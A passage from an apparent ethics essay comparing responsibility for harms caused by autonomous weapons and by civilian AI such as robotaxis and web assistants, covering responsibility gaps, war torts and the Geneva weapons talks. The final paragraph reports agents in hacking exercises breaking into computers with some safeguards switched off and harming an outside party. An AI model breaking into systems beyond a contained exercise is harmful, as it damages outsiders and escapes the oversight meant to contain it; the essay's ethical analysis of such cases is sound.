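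Suppose a drone has a 1 in 200 chance on each patrol of mistaking surrendering soldiers for fighters. The commander creates that risk each time she sends the drone out, and she can avoid it by keeping the drone on the ground. She therefore controls whether anyone faces the risk, but not whether a particular group of soldiers dies, because the same order usually leads to no such attack. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control to partly ground her responsibility. He adds that she may be answerable, much as Kiener uses the word, without being to blame.

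Himmelreich's reply works well for a drone that makes mistakes at a known rate. It is less convincing for Sparrow's vengeful aircraft, because a commander who has never heard of such behaviour may not know that she is creating the risk. Himmelreich answers the claim that commanders lack control, but he deliberately sets aside the knowledge condition, so the question of what they should have known remains open.

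Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a different answer in 2022. They argue that a person can be responsible for an unpredictable weapon if she accepts that responsibility beforehand. In this *moral gambit*, as they call it, she hopes the weapon will work as intended and agrees to answer for it personally if it doesn't. They allow this gamble for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, so their answer does not apply to the aircraft in Sparrow's example.

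An officer's accepting responsibility before she launches a weapon has one advantage over a company's accepting it after an accident, because the officer can't wait to see how bad the damage is before deciding what to say. But she must be free to refuse, and a young lieutenant whose superiors order her to launch the weapon may not be.

Other critics look beyond the officer who gives the order. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, concludes bluntly that there are "no killer robots, just us".

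Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, suggests dividing up the consequences. The manufacturer might compensate the victims and the commander might lose a promotion, while someone else faces criminal punishment. To divide them fairly, Smith asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the company's chief executive, a politician or the lieutenant. Nobody would then choose a system that put all the blame on the lieutenant.

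Smith, who has taught military ethics, also gives a good reason to look for fault higher up. He has seen computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence which weapons the armed forces buy. They contained no civilians. If a weapon that an army chose with their help later killed civilians, the people who commissioned the simulations could hardly say that nothing had gone wrong before the launch.

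### What carries over to taxis and errands

Sparrow's search for someone to blame applies to Y's assistant with few changes, but his conclusion about what armies may deploy doesn't. An army sets out to kill people, so it's reasonable to demand that somebody answer for each decision to kill. The company whose carefully tested car killed the woman in the patterned coat never decided that anyone should die. If nobody is to blame for her death, that alone doesn't show that the company should have kept its cars off the road.

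The relatives' right to an explanation does apply here too, since they lose as much either way. Himmelreich's point about risk also fits companies, perhaps better than it fits commanders, because Y can test its assistant for months without being under attack and can withdraw it later. But by his definition Alice also controls a risk, because her assistant can't break into anything if she never uses it. Treating her like Y on that basis would be harsh. They differ in what each could reasonably have known, which his account leaves out.

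The chain of command is harder to apply to AI systems built for harmless purposes. A general can order a colonel to change a procedure, and a government can usually find out who approved what. Y may have bought its model from one company and its clicking software from another, and it can't give orders to either, so contracts, regulators and courts have to do the work of a chain of command. Smith's question about fair rules is still useful. Someone who might end up in Rafaela Vasquez's position would never agree to a system in which the safety driver was the only person a court convicted after Tempe.

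### Death by a machine's decision

Even if we could always find a responsible person, some people would object to autonomous weapons because of how they kill. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. A machine can't understand what a life is worth. It compares sensor readings with a description of a target, and the person it kills can't appeal to anyone for mercy.

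Critics answer that a bomb doesn't understand the value of life either, and that a soldier who hates his victims doesn't treat them with dignity. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, it would also be odd to justify the additional deaths on the grounds that a human had made the decision.

The comparison with a bomb misses part of the objection, because a person normally decides where to drop a bomb. Land mines are more like autonomous weapons. Sparrow condemns mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill, so a defender of the dignity objection can condemn both. The point about lives saved is more serious, because dignity may be a good reason to leave the decision to a human when the expected deaths are about equal, but it seems a weak reason if many more people will die as a result.

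The dignity objection barely applies to ordinary accidents. The car's software failed to detect the woman in the patterned coat, so it made no judgement that she should die. The objection would apply more strongly to a car that compared two pedestrians and steered towards one of them, or to hospital software that decided which patient should have the only ventilator. Neither is a weapon, but both would reduce somebody's claim to live to a calculation. So the objection seems to be about machines that choose among people, whatever their makers built them for.

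### War torts

The law of war gives victims least when it comes to compensation. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has pointed out that war crimes generally require someone to have acted wilfully, and when an autonomous weapon goes wrong, it may be that nobody did. A state must make reparation for its unlawful acts but owes nothing for lawful ones. The families of the two villagers killed in the night-time strike would therefore have no right to compensation, even though the commander expected those deaths.

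In 2016 Crootof proposed *war torts*, under which states would pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from armed conflict generally, including harm from lawful attacks. The villagers' families could then claim compensation without showing that the commander did anything wrong.

Crootof takes the idea from peacetime accident law, where strict liability already exists. A broad version would go further than the EU's product liability directive, which still requires the family of the woman in the patterned coat to show that the car was defective. It would cover the villagers' deaths even though nothing was wrong with the weapon that killed them. If civilian law copied the broad version, every victim of a robotaxi would receive compensation, and the company could no longer defend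 itself by arguing that a car with a good average record isn't defective.

Even if rich states treated the payments as a fee for killing civilians, they would have a new reason to hold back, because they already kill some lawfully and owe nothing. Enforcement is the bigger obstacle. A court can seize a taxi company's assets, but states rarely let foreign courts judge their wars, and they would have to agree to this system before it could bind them.

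Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, treat civilian AI and autonomous weapons together, and observe that in both fields makers blame users and users blame the technology. They suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. They also describe basing liability on who benefits, which is close to Honoré's argument about winnings and losses. Under that approach, the state is more clearly liable for a military strike than the officer who launched it.

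### Geneva and the courts

The two kinds of harm also fall under different institutions. Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews, its members met for a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 and gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding.

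Yeni Şafak reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can regulate. More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and the month before, at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, 163 had backed a call to negotiate. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia reportedly opposed binding rules.

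Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans can't meaningfully control. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its officials regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She has a point, since the talks had gone on for more than ten years without getting this far, but countries that want no binding rules have lost very little.

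Existing law covers autonomous weapons. An army that attacks indiscriminately breaks Article 51 whatever weapons it uses. A new treaty could make the limits more precise and stop some weapons before anyone uses them. This matters because victims of war have little chance of compensation.

By contrast, companies can sell most civilian products without any international agreement, and victims can sue if something goes wrong. Domestic authorities can also act quickly, as California's did when they barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Nobody has that kind of power over the armed forces of a large country. The civilian system also has gaps, since the EU directive doesn't cover companies like Z, but a person injured by a robotaxi still has a much better chance of being compensated than one injured by a missile.

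### Is the contrast overstated?

A sceptic could say that a system's purpose matters little to the people it hurts. A broken spine is the same injury whether a drone or a delivery van causes it. Products built for harmless purposes can also kill more people than many weapons do. Cars are not designed to kill, yet Scharre put deaths on American roads at over 30,000 a year.

The sceptic is right about compensation. If two people have the same injury and the same medical bills, it's hard to see why one should get less because they were hurt in an attack aimed at someone else nearby. The number of deaths is also a good reason to spend more effort on road safety than on some rare weapon. But cars and weapons still need different justifications. A car company can defend its product by showing that it makes people safer or that they share fairly in its benefits. An army can't defend a weapon that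 way to the soldiers it aims at, so it needs to show that they are liable to attack.

The sceptic's best point is that many AI systems have no single purpose. Sparrow describes software that interprets radar data for a fighter pilot and shows which aircraft are probably hostile. It never fires anything, but the pilot may kill people because of what it displays. Suppose Y's model can read websites for Alice and also search drone footage for army lorries. Y could truthfully say it had built a general tool for understanding images and text, even if people in the lorries were killed because the model found them.

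It therefore makes sense to ask about the purpose of a particular use, but not of the model in general. One can ask whether the people running the system would count an injury as success. They would when an army uses the model to choose lorries to bomb, but not when Alice books a class. If Y signs a contract for the army's work, it is helping to build a weapon, and it should find out how often the model mistakes a school bus for an army lorry. If the army uses the model without telling Y, Y hasn't chosen that purpose, though it may have had good reason to expect it.

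OpenAI's hacking exercises are harder to classify. The company ran them to measure a danger, which is a harmless and probably useful aim, but agents succeeded in the exercises by breaking into computers. The closest comparison may be an artillery range, where people fire real shells at practice targets and have to make sure that none lands outside the range. If a shell hit a nearby farm, the people running the range could not call the damage a surprising result of a peaceful activity, because shells are made to do damage. OpenAI owed outsiders similar care when it trained agents to attack computers and switched off some of their safeguards. It also had no war to justify harming anyone, and Hugging Face had done nothing to make itself liable to attack.
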